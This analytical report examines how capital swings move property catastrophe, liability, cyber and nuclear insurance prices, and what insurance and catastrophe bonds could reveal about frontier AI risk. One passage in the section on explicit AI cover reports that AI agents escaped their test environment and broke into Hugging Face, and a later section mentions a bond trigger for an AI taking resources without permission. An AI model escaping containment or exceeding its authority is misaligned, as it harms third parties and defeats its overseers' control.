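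The American index rose further. Artemis' *Guy Carpenter U.S. Property Catastrophe Rate-On-Line Index* shows that by July 2026 it had fallen 22% from its peak but was still 62% above its 2017 low, so the peak was about 108% above the low. Someone who assumed that the multiple hadn't changed would have concluded that American catastrophe risk had doubled in seven years.

### The fall since 2024

Property catastrophe reinsurance prices began to fall in the middle of 2024, despite above-average losses. Catastrophes had cost insurers nearly $50 billion in the first half of that year, 8% more than the five-year average after inflation, according to a Reuters report carried in XM's *Property catastrophe reinsurance rates fall in July, report says*. Investors had bought $11.9 billion of new catastrophe bonds in the same six months, a record for a first half.

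High prices had given reinsurers large profits, and they kept much of the money. AM Best estimated that they would enter 2026 with about $540 billion of traditional capital, and that investors in catastrophe bonds and similar contracts would supply another $120 billion. Both the total and the profits were unusually high, and AM Best expected 2025 to be the third straight year in which reinsurers earned more than their cost of capital.

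One estimate put the fall in rates at the January 2026 renewals at 10–20%. Dyson (2026) reports that three brokers' indices fell by 15%, 14.7% and 12%, and that the brokers blamed surplus capacity. By July the global rate on line was down about 16%, according to Guy Carpenter's *July 1, 2026 reinsurance renewals* (2026). Artemis calls that the biggest annual decline since the late 1990s, steeper than in any year of the 2010s soft market.

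The swings in capital and price look like this side by side:

| Period | Capital | Property catastrophe prices |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–17 | Alternative capital grows strongly | Global index falls by more than a quarter |
| 2018 | Alternative capital at a new high despite heavy losses | US index rises by less than 15% |
| First half of 2022 | Reinsurance capital falls 12% | US index rises by about 15% |
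| 2022–24 | Reinsurers struggle to attract capital at first | Global index rises by at least 23% |
| 2025 | Record $663 billion, with alternative capital up 15% | Global index falls 8% |
| First half of 2026 | Total up another 5%, alternative capital up 9% | Global index falls 16% |

The 2025 capital figure is Guy Carpenter's, from *Guy Carpenter Report Finds Soft Reinsurance Market Persists* (2026). The 2026 growth rates are from another broker, Gallagher Re. *Reinsurers enter 2027 renewals with record capital* (2026), published by Insurance Business, reports that Gallagher Re counted nearly $688 billion in mid-2026, almost $147 billion of it alternative capital. Brokers differ on what to include, and Aon's wider measure came to $790 billion three months earlier, so the growth rates are more reliable than the levels.

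Gallagher Re's figures imply that capital grew by about $33 billion in six months and that alternative capital made up about $12 billion of that. Outside investors, who provide a fifth of the capital, therefore supplied over a third of the growth. Most of the surplus capital, though, was the reinsurers' own money, largely retained profits. In this soft market, outside capital has added to a surplus that the previous hard market created.

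*Global property cat rates down 16% as softening extends into July renewals* (Wells, 2026) reports that, for American cover on single large properties, buyers with recent losses paid the same as before or up to 10% more, while the others paid 5–15% less. These prices reflected both plentiful capital and a revised view of particular buyers. In the Middle East and North Africa, rates fell by 10–15% during a war, although these property contracts may not cover war damage.

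### The January 2027 renewals

In early December 2026, insurers and reinsurers were still negotiating the contracts that start on 1 January 2027. Talks had begun late, according to Hannover Re (Evans 2026, *Reinsurance renewals running later than usual, focus remains largely on price*). A manager at the French reinsurer SCOR said in November that many insurers hadn't yet asked for quotes.

The SCOR manager saw European catastrophe prices falling by high single-digit to low double-digit percentages, according to Sabah's *Avrupa’da reasürans fiyatlarında çift haneli düşüş* (2026). The article suggests that this fall may be slower than the previous year's 15% drop in the European index. J.P. Morgan forecast a decline of 10–20%, according to Beinsure's *J.P. Morgan forecasts 20% drop in property cat reinsurance rates* (2026), so the fall could also be faster. Prices for marine, energy and war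 cover were still rising after heavy losses.

Reinsurers have started to plan for lower profits. On 4 December Swiss Re (2026) set a target for 2027 earnings per share 2% below the equivalent target for 2026, citing competition in property lines. It also announced a buyback of up to $1 billion of its shares. So capital does leave a traditional reinsurer when it can't earn enough, but only after two years of falling prices, and $1 billion is small beside the $33 billion that the industry added in half a year.

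Prices also swing less outside catastrophe cover. *Swiss Re schockt mit Prognose 2027* (2026), on a German investors' site, reports that the three largest European reinsurers accepted prices about 5% lower on average at the 2026 renewals, adjusted for inflation and changes in risk. Their prices fell a third as much as the property catastrophe index, presumably because they also sell many other kinds of cover.

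### How much reached American homeowners

Reinsurance prices matter to households because insurers pass them on. In *Property Insurance and Disaster Risk*, Keys and Mulder (2024) measured how much of the cost insurers pass on. No good public record of home premiums existed, so they calculated premiums from mortgage payments. Many American borrowers make one monthly payment that covers the loan, property tax and insurance, so subtracting the loan, the tax and any mortgage insurance leaves the home premium. This method produced over 74 million premiums from 2014 to 2024.

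The average premium rose from $1,690 in 2017 to $2,750 in 2024, an increase of 28% after inflation. To explain the rise, researchers gave each zip code a fixed disaster risk score based on its expected yearly damage per dollar of building. They estimated for each year how much higher premiums were in riskier zip codes than in safer ones with similar building values and residents. Premiums in a zip code one standard deviation riskier were $220 higher in 2017 and $615 higher in 2024, so the price of the same measured risk nearly tripled.

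The total increase was about $1,065 for the average home. Higher building costs explain $385 of it, or about 35%, and the higher price of disaster risk explains $225, or about 20%. The other $455 or so is unexplained by this calculation.

A higher price for the same measured risk isn't necessarily caused by a change in capital, because insurers may have decided that the measure understated the risk. Keys and Mulder also compared places with similar expected losses but different patterns of loss. In some counties, months with heavy claims tend to be heavy for the rest of the state too, as happens with hurricanes, so insurers there need more reinsurance. If reinsurance had become more expensive only because damage everywhere was costing more, premiums should not have risen faster in those counties.

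A 10% increase in reinsurance prices raised premiums by 2.6% where local and statewide losses were perfectly correlated. Excluding Florida, which had its own problems with fraud and litigation, and allowing the pricing of risk to vary by state lowered the estimate to 1.7%. In the most exposed tenth of zip codes, higher reinsurance prices had added $425 to the yearly premium by 2024, which accounts for about 45% of the rise in the price of disaster risk there. Insurers also dropped about 30% more policies in the most exposed counties.

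The paper calls this a reinsurance shock. Its markup on reinsurance includes any gap between the price and the insurer's own estimate of claims, even if the gap arises because reinsurers have become more pessimistic. The paper therefore tests whether the shock was larger where climate models project that hurricane and wildfire risk will grow by 2053. Among the most exposed zip codes, the shock was $515 in the third with the most projected growth and $205 in the third with the least. Risks in 2053 shouldn't raise the price of a one-year policy unless sellers think the risk has already begun to rise.

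Scarce capital could explain the $205 and part of the rest, but it can't easily explain the gap between the two figures. The estimate for a place with no expected growth in risk is also too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

### Was the 2023 rise a correction?

If reinsurers had been charging too little, the 2023 price rise corrected this, and the new premiums were a better guide to the risk than the old ones. This view has considerable support. Losses had exceeded $50 billion every year since 2017, and Keys and Mulder cite several years of low returns for the industry before prices jumped. Reinsurers were also revising their models, including those for floods in Europe.

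Recent modelling supports the view that those years were not exceptionally unlucky. Verisk's *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026) puts the expected insured loss from natural catastrophes at $171 billion a year. In 2025, insured losses exceeded $100 billion for the sixth year in a row, and Verisk attributes below-average years to luck. Verisk sells catastrophe models, so it has an interest in their importance, but sellers of cover who had treated each bad year as a fluke would have had reason to reconsider.

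Inflation would also have raised a fair price. Keys and Mulder's figures imply that consumer prices rose by about 27% between 2017 and 2024, and building costs rose faster. A layer might, for example, start to pay when an insurer's losses from one storm pass $200 million. After 27% inflation, a storm that would once have cost $158 million is enough to trigger it. If the chance of a loss halves each time its size doubles, as is roughly true of some catastrophe losses, the layer pays out 27% more often even if the weather is unchanged. The Guy Carpenter index tracks the dollars paid on a consistent set of contracts and is not adjusted for this effect.

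The speed of the reversal is evidence against this. The American reinsurance index lost 22% in two years, although no modelling firm announced that hurricanes had become rarer. AM Best attributes the good results since 2023 partly to higher attachment points and the lack of very large single events in 2025, but returns were high enough for long enough to suggest that sellers were charging more than the risk required. House buyers seem to have expected the extra cost to last. Keys and Mulder found that $425 a year in added premiums went with home values about $43,900 lower, as if buyers had expected to pay the $425 forever and discounted it at 1%, though they warn that the ratio is imprecise.

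Comparing two soft markets gives a rough way to separate the effect of capital on prices from other causes. Capital was plentiful in both 2017 and mid-2026, so most of the 62% rise in the American index between those dates should come from something else, such as inflation, better models or higher risk. The 2024 peak was 28% above the mid-2026 level, and that 28% is a reasonable first estimate of the capital effect.

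This estimate is probably too low, because prices were still falling. If American rates drop another 10–20% in January 2027, as J.P. Morgan forecasts, the lasting rise since 2017 shrinks to between 30% and 46%, and the 2024 peak will have been 42–60% above the soft-market price. But if 2026 prices have fallen below the cost of the risk, which is possible under Winter's theory of excess capital but not under Gron's, some of that gap reflects underpricing in 2026 rather than overpricing in 2024.

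## Do liability and cyber insurance swing in the same way?

Catastrophe cover gives the clearest evidence of a capital effect because there are models of its expected losses and claims arrive fairly soon. But an AI developer would have more use for liability insurance, which pays when other people sue the policyholder for harm, and cyber insurance, which pays for hacking and software failures. Prices of both swing a great deal. It is much harder to show that capital causes these swings, and capital may play a fairly small part in liability insurance.

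### The liability crisis of 1985–86

In the early 1980s, American businesses paid less and less for general liability insurance. In 1985–86 premiums jumped, many firms struggled to find cover, and insurers rewrote their policies. Harrington and Danzon note in *Price Cutting in Liability Insurance Markets* (1994) that insurers were also greatly raising their estimates of what they owed on policies sold years before.

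One explanation is that liability cover had become more expensive to provide. Expected claims had grown and interest rates had fallen, so insurers needed more money up front for claims due years later. An insurer that expects to pay $100 in five years and earns 10% a year on its investments needs $62 today. If the expected claim rises to $130 and the interest rate falls to 7%, it needs $93, or 49% more, even if it has plenty of capital. Claims had also become harder to predict, which raises the price further.

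The other explanation, Winter's capacity constraint theory, is that the revisions to old claims used up insurers' capital, so they could back less new cover and prices rose above cost.

The evidence suggests that higher costs explain a large part of the premium increases and the shortage of cover. *Insurance Price Volatility and Underwriting Cycles* cites studies by Harrington and Litan showing that growth in forecast claims, and in uncertainty about them, caused a material share of both. The evidence for the capital explanation is weaker. In Winter's data for the 1980s, insurers tended to pay out more per dollar of premium when they had less capital. His theory predicts the opposite, though his figures left out reinsurers' capital.

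Expected claims and interest rates don't fully explain the price swings, though. Harrington and Danzon compared the industry's premiums, after expenses, with its own loss forecasts, discounted to allow for interest rates. Premiums fell faster than the forecasts in the early 1980s and rose faster in 1985–86. Scarce capital, a correction of earlier prices that were too low, or greater uncertainty could have caused the difference.

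In liability insurance, it is harder than after a hurricane to tell whether prices rose because insurers lost capital or because they expect higher claims. Suppose an insurer has set aside $300 million for old claims and holds $100 million of capital. Courts then become more generous, and all its claims cost 10% more. The insurer loses $30 million, nearly a third of its capital, and expected claims on its next policy are also 10% higher. If it raises its price by 25%, the extra 15 points could reflect the lost capital or a guess that courts will become still more generous.

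Froot and O'Connell dealt with this problem by looking at cover for unrelated disasters. Catastrophe reinsurance did get more expensive in the mid-1980s, but costly windstorms also struck in 1985–86, so this comparison can't settle the question for the liability crisis.

### Claims that arrive years later

Liability claims take a long time to settle. Harrington and Danzon report that at the end of 1989, insurers still had not paid 11.8% of the estimated cost of accidents in 1980. Medical malpractice insurance, which covers doctors and hospitals against patients' lawsuits, is also slow to pay out. *"Crises" in Medical Malpractice Insurance* (Harrington, Danzon and Epstein, 2008) reports that about a third of the losses on a policy covering events in a given year remain unpaid five years later. At the end of 1996, more than 40% of the estimated cost of 1994 events was still an allowance for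 claims not yet reported or for growth in claims already on file.

This makes it hard for outsiders to know what loss the insurer expected when it sold the policy. They can see the forecast it reported, but it may have adjusted that figure to reduce its tax or to hide a low price from regulators. They can also wait for the final loss, but that reflects good or bad luck as well.

Suppose an insurer charges $120, after expenses, for cover that it forecasts will cost $100 in today's money, a multiple of 1.2. Ten years later, the claims have come to $150. If the insurer should have foreseen this, the true multiple was 0.8 and it sold the cover at a loss. If the courts changed the rules in the meantime, 1.2 was right when it sold the policy. The accounts would not show which explanation was correct, whereas the documents for a catastrophe bond give an expected loss before anyone buys it.

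If lawsuits over harm from AI take as long as malpractice suits, developers will have replaced several generations of models before anyone knows whether the premium was too low.

Insurers reduced the problem in malpractice by changing the contract. By the 1990s most had switched to claims-made policies, which cover claims that patients file during the policy year rather than events that happen during it. Only about 15% of the losses on these policies remain unpaid after five years. But the premium is then a price for this year's lawsuits, many of which concern earlier mistakes. For an AI developer, a claims-made premium would partly reflect the risk from systems the company had already released.

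### Price cutting before the crises

Many in the industry blamed the 1985–86 crisis on reckless price cutting in the years before it. Harrington and Danzon tested this with data on individual insurers from 1980–82. They looked at later revisions to each insurer's loss forecasts. Lacking prices for comparable policies, they also looked at how fast each insurer's premiums grew, because an insurer that charges too little should attract customers quickly.

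Insurers that grew faster did revise their forecasts upward by more. Harrington and Danzon compared different kinds of insurers to tell whether the cause was poor forecasting or gambling with policyholders' money. If the cause was poor information, inexperienced insurers should have done worse, but experience generally made no significant difference. Mutual insurers, which belong to their policyholders and have less reason to gamble, generally grew more slowly and revised their forecasts less than shareholder-owned insurers. Insurers that passed more of their liabilities to reinsurers grew faster and made larger revisions, which fits the suspicion that some used reinsurance to hide low prices.

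These results point to gambling more than to ignorance, but they don't show how far prices were below cost. The test also relies on differences between insurers, which can disappear from the data when underpricing is at its worst. Careful insurers may cut prices for a while to keep customers they have spent money to win, and if they all match the reckless insurers, the test can't tell them apart.

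Harrington and Danzon also found that the whole industry had underestimated its claims, especially reinsurers and specialists in the kinds of liability whose claims take longest to settle. So much of the shortfall came from a mistake that cautious and reckless insurers shared, and averaging many insurers' premiums wouldn't have corrected it.

Malpractice insurance went through something similar about fifteen years later. After adjusting for inflation, the median state's premiums for internists, surgeons and obstetricians rose by 0–2% a year in 1996 and 1997, and by 17–18% in 2003. In some states they rose by as much as 60% in 2001–02. In December 2001 the St. Paul Companies, for decades the largest malpractice insurer, announced it was leaving the business.

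Harrington and colleagues applied the earlier method to the soft market of 1994–99, using national figures for each insurance group. Among growing groups, the faster a group grew, the more it later raised its loss forecasts, as we would expect if it had charged too little. Underpricing was probably more common among insurers that didn't specialise in malpractice. This time they couldn't tell whether insurers had gambled or had misjudged their likely losses, because a company with a sideline in malpractice might be prone to both. The link between growth and forecast revisions was smaller and less reliable when they repeated the analysis for individual companies, and there were too few insolvencies to show whether rapid growth led to failure.

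They claim only that price cutting made the later crisis worse. In their industry-wide figures, changes in claims and interest rates account for much of the variation in malpractice premiums. Neale, Eastman and Drake (2009) go further in *Dynamics of the market for medical malpractice insurance*, concluding that insurers' losses were the main reason the market deteriorated between 1998 and 2003.

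Neither study gives scarce capital the main role. Harrington and colleagues also describe earlier work by Danzon and others on the same hard market, which found no evidence that losses of capital had raised malpractice premiums. It did find some evidence that insurers that had lost capital were more likely to stop selling cover in particular states, and that small insurers and recent entrants were much more likely to leave. Capital seems to have affected the availability of cover more than its price. The result doesn't rule out an effect on premiums, because a shortage that hit every insurer equally might not show up in a comparison between them, but it is much weaker support for one than the property evidence.

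Insurers also change which customers they accept. Lei and Browne (2017), in *Underwriting Strategy and the Underwriting Cycle in Medical Malpractice Insurance*, found that malpractice insurers spread into more lines and more states in soft markets, paying less attention to whether a state capped damages, and retreated in hard markets. From 1992 to 2010, the correlation between the typical insurer's concentration on malpractice and its combined ratio (claims and expenses divided by premiums) was −0.90. Insurers with weakened capital were also more selective.

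An insurer's average premium can understate how much the price swings for any one customer. If the insurer drops its riskiest states in a hard market, its average premium rises less than the price for a doctor it still covers.

### Different lines at the same time

Recent prices for different lines of insurance have not all moved together, though we might expect plentiful capital to lower them all because insurers can use the same capital for several lines. *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Extend Decline in Q2 2026* (2026) reports that property rates fell 12% worldwide in the second quarter, while rates for casualty, which is mostly liability insurance, rose 2%. These figures come from an index by the broker Marsh that compares what its clients pay at each renewal with what they paid a year earlier.

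The table compares that quarter with the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. The 2025 figures come from Marsh's *Global commercial insurance rates fall 4% in Q3 2025* (2025). The figures for the third quarter of 2026 come from Hemenway's *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization* (2026) and ECO's *Preços dos seguros comerciais no mundo caem 5% no terceiro trimestre* (2026). Each figure is a change over a year, so compounding the two third-quarter figures gives the change over two years.

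| Line | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Two years to Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property | −8% | −12% | −10% | −17% |
| Cyber | −6% | −4% | −4% | −10% |
| Financial and professional | −5% | −3% | −3% | −8% |
| Casualty, worldwide | +3% | +2% | +1% | +4% |
| Casualty, United States | +8% | +7% | +6% | +14% |

Marsh's clients are mostly large companies, so the index may not describe what a small firm pays. It also tracks rates rather than the ratio of premium to expected loss, so part of each change may reflect a change in insurers' estimates of the risk.

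American casualty is the exception, which Marsh attributes to frequent and expensive claims, many involving very large jury awards. Rate changes differ a lot even within liability. Insurance Journal's *Rates in Review* (2025) reports that in the third quarter of 2025, rates for American excess casualty, which pays only for losses above the limit of a company's main policy, rose by 16%, while those for workers' compensation fell by 5%. Excess cover is the part most exposed to huge awards and, of these lines, the closest to what a developer would need for a catastrophic AI accident.

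These figures allow a rough estimate of how much insurers raised their view of American liability costs. If cheaper capital had no effect on casualty prices, the two-year price rise implies that expected costs rose by about 14%. If cheaper capital alone would have lowered casualty prices by 17%, as much as property prices fell, expected costs must have risen by about 38% (1.14 divided by 0.83). The actual increase is probably somewhere in between, because a quiet hurricane season also helped lower property prices, and some investors may not want to put capital into claims that take ten years to settle.

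The price of casualty cover may have risen more than the index shows. Hemenway reports that in late 2026 insurers were becoming more selective about this cover and asking for higher attachment points, so some buyers were paying more for a policy that would pay out less often.

### Cyber prices since 2020

Cyber insurance is a newer and smaller market, with nearly $15 billion of premiums worldwide in 2025. Dyson (2026) reports that cyber insurance prices rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 after a surge of claims for ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Prices have fallen since the third quarter of 2023.

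The rise followed an increase in losses. In an appendix to the 2025 article, Trout reviews how insurers have priced catastrophes in several lines. The review shows that loss ratios rose dramatically in 2020 and 2021 and that insurers quickly raised premiums to compensate. Trout attributes the losses to the pandemic, because criminals exploited people's fears and companies had moved to remote work before their security was ready. Insurers had foreseen neither. They had lost money on cyber policies and had good reason to expect more attacks, so they probably raised prices more because their beliefs about the risk had changed than because they lacked capital.

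Loss ratios later returned to their earlier level, which suggests that insurers had raised prices at least enough to cover the growth in claims. Their customers may also have become safer, since some insurers had begun to require multi-factor authentication, where a password alone isn't enough to log in. Both would give insurers room to cut prices.

The record of prices and claims is patchy, but it looks roughly like this:

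| Period | Claims | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–19 | The NotPetya and WannaCry attacks of 2017 cost insurers about $3.1 billion, yet the loss ratio that year was only 32.4% | Stable |
| 2020–21 | Ransomware claims surge and loss ratios jump | Rise sharply |
| 2024 | A faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike costs insurers an estimated $0.4–1.5 billion | Falling |
| 2025 | A cyberattack stops production at Jaguar Land Rover for more than a month, though some of the losses were uninsured | 6% lower on the year in the third quarter |
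| 2026 | Insurers report more claims and more expensive ones | 4% lower on the year in the second and third quarters |

From 2024 on, prices and claims seem to have moved in opposite directions. The evidence on claims is thin, consisting mainly of what people in the trade told Dyson. A manager at the insurer QBE said claims had become more frequent, but a Marsh broker, Serena France-Hayhurst, called claims in Britain relatively benign. A growing market will also produce more claims even if each customer is as safe as before. S&P Global, which rates insurers, nevertheless describes risk exposure as rising while premium rates decline. In Rzeczpospolita's *Ceny polis na świecie nadal spadają*, a manager at Marsh's Polish office likewise says that a 4% fall in cyber rates doesn't mean cyber risk is shrinking.

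The price for the same protection has probably fallen by more than Marsh's index shows. Dyson describes insurers adding features to win customers, such as new cover for small suppliers whose main buyer has to stop production. In Britain, prices fell by 7% on average, but by 19% for companies with revenues of £1 billion to £5 billion.

Insurers still say that their prices are high enough, and they may be right. Suppose expected claims were initially 40% of premiums, a multiple of 2.5. Prices then fall by 10%, as they did over the two years to late 2026, and expected claims per customer rise by 10%, an illustrative figure. Claims now take up 49% of premiums, and the multiple is about 2. According to Trout, insurers usually aim for 40–60%, so they would still be making an acceptable profit. But anyone who assumed that the multiple was still 2.5 would conclude that cyber risk had fallen by 10%,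 when it had risen by 10%.

In the hurricane examples, the capital effect mostly made a rise in risk look larger than it was, but in the cyber example it would make risk appear to move in the opposite of its true direction.

Trout also argues that insurers have priced catastrophic cyber risk fairly well, because major incidents such as NotPetya did not upset their loss ratios. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in showing that insurers can price new technology, though it did not fund the research. The argument holds for losses of a few billion dollars but is much weaker for larger ones. Trout cites an estimate from the cyber insurer Coalition that American cyber insurers should expect a $30 billion loss once in 250 years. That is ten times the cost of NotPetya and twice global cyber premiums in 2025. Low loss ratios in years without such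 an event don't show that insurers charged enough to cover it.

Many policies would not pay for most of such a loss anyway. Trout notes that the profits depend partly on exclusions and on low limits for catastrophes. A cyber premium is therefore mainly a price for ordinary incidents, not an estimate of the worst case.

Dyson reports that the launch of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find weaknesses in software, made insurers wary. They also fear that criminals could use AI agents to attack many companies at once. So far, according to a cyber director at the insurer Markel, AI has mostly led to more convincing fraudulent emails and deepfakes. By the third quarter of 2026, Marsh listed AI-related cyber risks among the exposures that insurers examined most closely. Worldwide, cyber cover still cost 4% less than a year before, though American prices had stopped falling.

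It is unclear whether the American price is flat because insurers have started to charge for AI or because the supply of new capital has slowed. France-Hayhurst told Dyson that fewer new underwriting agencies were entering the market than 18 months earlier, which would slow the fall in prices regardless of anyone's view of AI. Insurers appear to have responded to the new risk mostly by asking customers harder questions, which a premium index doesn't measure.

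### One pool for nuclear power

Nuclear liability insurance works differently. American electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers had almost no accidents to learn from. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required plants to carry insurance and provided government money for losses above it. Insurers pooled their capacity in a single organisation, American Nuclear Insurers, which covers harm to the public from meltdowns and large radiation releases.

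Trout argues that this arrangement, effectively a state-approved monopoly, has been more stable than most insurance markets. The pool has offered cover continuously and made a profit. It has also kept a growing share of the risk instead of passing it to reinsurers, which Trout takes as a sign of confidence in its prices.

A pool could plausibly avoid the swings seen in other lines. It has no rivals to undercut it, so an insurer that is overly optimistic or gambling can't set the price. After an accident, it could recover its losses from premiums over many years, because its customers can't switch to a cheaper insurer that has no losses to recover. It also buys less reinsurance, so hard reinsurance markets affect it less.

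Trout's evidence comes largely from a report by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and is about the pool's conduct and structure. It doesn't include yearly premiums to compare with those for hurricanes or cyberattacks, so the claim that the pool's prices have been steady is mostly an inference. The pool also depends on capital that its member insurers could use elsewhere, and a large enough loss outside the pool could make them withdraw some of it.

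Trout also reports that the pool's maximum cover has hardly grown since 1957 after inflation. This slightly weakens the view that its members have become more confident. They seem willing to keep a larger share of a risk whose size they have capped, and the government originally provided cover above that cap.

A stable price isn't necessarily accurate either. A monopoly can charge well above cost for decades because no competitor forces it to stop. A 1981 study used a monopoly's average premiums to infer how often serious reactor accidents would happen, and those premiums could be too high for this reason.

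Differences between plants' premiums may be more informative about risk than the average premium. The pool inspects each reactor site and gives it an engineering rating, which can add a surcharge to the basic premium. These ratings correlate with the regulator's reports and with a mostly private safety index kept by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. If the pool needed a higher return on its capital, every plant's premium would probably go up, but the plants' ranking could stay the same.

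## Who would insure frontier AI, and who proposes to read the price?

Nothing like the nuclear pool exists for frontier AI. Companies that build or use AI rely on ordinary insurers and a few specialists, and most of their cover comes from policies that don't mention AI. Insurers call this silent cover. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, put over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that plan and act with little human supervision) in this category as of March 2026. The insurer may have to pay for harm it never considered, and because it has charged nothing for the risk, there is no AI premium to read. Insurers treated terrorism in much the same way before September 2001.

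The 90% figure is weakly supported. A Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* attributes it to the broker Aon, where three of Trout's co-authors work, so the paper and the report probably rely on the same estimate. Insurers also can't measure their exposure if they don't ask their customers about AI. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), led the work. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, describes AIUC as a San Francisco firm that certifies and insures AI agents, so it gains if insurers and their customers decide that AI needs a separate policy.

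### What insurers cover, exclude and leave unclear

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, older types of policy and exclusions, using what insurers had made public by May 2026. Insurers had taken a visible position on 461 of the 1,430 combinations. They claimed to cover the loss in about 53% of these, left coverage unclear in 28% and excluded the loss in 20%. The 53% is an upper limit, because the researchers counted a threat as covered if a product page named it, and the actual contract may be narrower.

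For the harms most relevant to AI companies, the position in 2026 was roughly this:

| Harm | Insurance position |
|---|---|
| False or invented output | Several sellers name it, including Armilla, AIUC, Testudo and Munich Re |
| A model whose accuracy decays over time | Munich Re backs guarantees of performance, and Armilla covers it too |
| Copyright infringement | Tokio Marine Kiln and CFC extend older policies for legal defence |
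| Fraud using faked voices or video | Coalition pays for the response, but recovering stolen money depends on the wording of crime policies |
| A break-in by someone else's AI agent | The victim's cyber policy may pay, though it doesn't mention AI |
| Damage that a company's own agent does to others | Older policies may not pay, and a few specialists sell explicit cover |
| Injury or property damage from generative AI | New standard wording lets insurers exclude it from general liability policies |
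| One model failure that hits many insured companies at once | No public product covers an insurer's combined loss |

The number of products that explicitly cover a harm doesn't track how often that harm occurs. In a companion study, Leung and colleagues matched the same threats to 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Sellers claimed to cover decaying accuracy in seven products, although it had caused none of the incidents. Only three products covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Sellers seem to prefer harms that they can define and test in advance, so the existence of a policy is poor evidence that the harm is common.

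Exclusions are also spreading. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals, and Leung and colleagues judged that it rules out 39 of their 55 threats. Trout and colleagues report that American regulators have approved over 80% of the AI exclusions insurers have filed. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that similar wording will soon reach most commercial lines. If an insurer excludes AI from a policy and keeps the premium the same, the remaining cover is more expensive, but an index of premiums won't show any increase.

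### Who sells explicit cover, and how much

Armilla raised its coverage limit to $25 million in January 2026, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. Both are managing general agents, firms that choose customers and set terms while other insurers bear the losses. Testudo and Vouch work the same way, and much of the capital behind these agents comes from Lloyd's of London. Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018.

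Trout and colleagues call the new products expensive, scarce and often narrow, with limits a tenth or a hundredth of what the largest corporate users of AI will need. There is also almost no claims record to compare with the premiums. Armilla and AIUC had been selling liability cover for less than two years when Leung and colleagues wrote, and Munich Re doesn't publish its losses for this business.

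In July 2026, agents developed by OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an article by the British law firm Stewarts, explains how insurance might respond to such an attack. A typical cyber policy pays for unauthorised access whether a person or a program is responsible, so the victim may well have cover. The developer's cyber policy would not automatically pay for damage the agent did elsewhere, and its professional liability policy would generally require the victim to show that the developer had done something wrong. Developers therefore have the least certain cover for the kind of harm that could become catastrophic.

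By October the incidents had made insurers more worried, but coverage limits had not visibly changed. Hindustan Times reports that Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models covers at most $50 million, the same figure that AIUC advertised in the spring. Verisk was considering a further exclusion for AI agents. Nick Studer, who runs the insurance arm of the broker Marsh, said there was too little capacity for every kind of risk created by the AI boom, but that this was changing. He also wrote to leading insurers that Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer excluded AI.

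Insurers continued to introduce AI cover for smaller customers. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that the insurer Cowbell will sell a separate AI policy to small and medium American businesses from 1 January 2027. The policy is meant to cover cases where AI agents exceed their authority, expose data or produce unsafe output.

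The biggest AI developers want far more cover than insurers supply. Insurers that specialise in AI say these developers face potential liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, though these insurers profit from such fears. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, said the developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that at this scale "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". A small policy may still be worth buying to reassure regulators and investors, because it shows that an outsider has tested the system. Part of the premium then pays for the inspection and the reassurance.

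### A price for catastrophic cover

Trout estimates from talks with insurers that catastrophic AI cover would cost roughly 6–10% of the limit, or $6–10 million for $100 million of cover. That rate is for cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, and Trout thinks supply would probably fail much past $500 million. These are impressions from private conversations, not prices anyone has paid, so they are best treated as orders of magnitude. Some buyers paid a similar rate, 7–10%, for terrorism cover early in 2002.

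An industry-wide lack of money can't explain a ceiling of $500 million, which is less than 0.1% of the $688 billion of reinsurance capital that Gallagher Re counted in mid-2026. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could absorb AI catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, though with some strain. They also think insurers could offer limits in the billions by 2030 if they share incident data, agree on standards and model the catastrophes.

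The obstacle seems to be insurers' willingness to sell, as it was in the hard market of 2021. If so, new capital that makes hurricane cover cheaper may do little for AI cover until insurers are more confident about the risk. The price of AI cover could then stay high through a soft market, and adjusting it only for the industry's capital would correct it too little.

Trout's case for using insurers as private regulators of frontier AI depends partly on premiums carrying information about risk. As insurers became more confident about how likely and severe the harms were, they would adjust developers' premiums and the requirements developers had to meet. Trout and colleagues cite nuclear power as a precedent. Insurers estimated about one serious accident in every 400 reactor-years, which a later study found to be the right order of magnitude, while a government report of the same era estimated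 one in 20,000. However, this is a single success, and the estimate came from an insurance pool that had no competitors.

### A catastrophe bond for AI developers

Some people propose using bonds instead of insurance to gauge the risk. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes that developers sponsor catastrophe bonds, whose collateral would help pay for the damage if a defined AI disaster occurred.

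Defining a disaster is the hardest part. Basing payment on court awards would be accurate but slow, leaving victims unpaid and investors uncertain for years. Basing it on a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission, would be quick, but the payment might not match the real damage. Using total AI losses across the industry would avoid arguments about which company was to blame, but it would weaken each company's reason to be careful. The proposal combines two of these triggers, so that a technical event would move the money into escrow and a court's finding of liability would release it.

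Leung and colleagues say there has been no AI catastrophe bond so far because there is no accepted trigger. A model provider might suffer an outage or withdraw a faulty model without causing much insured loss, so neither event is a good proxy for the damage.

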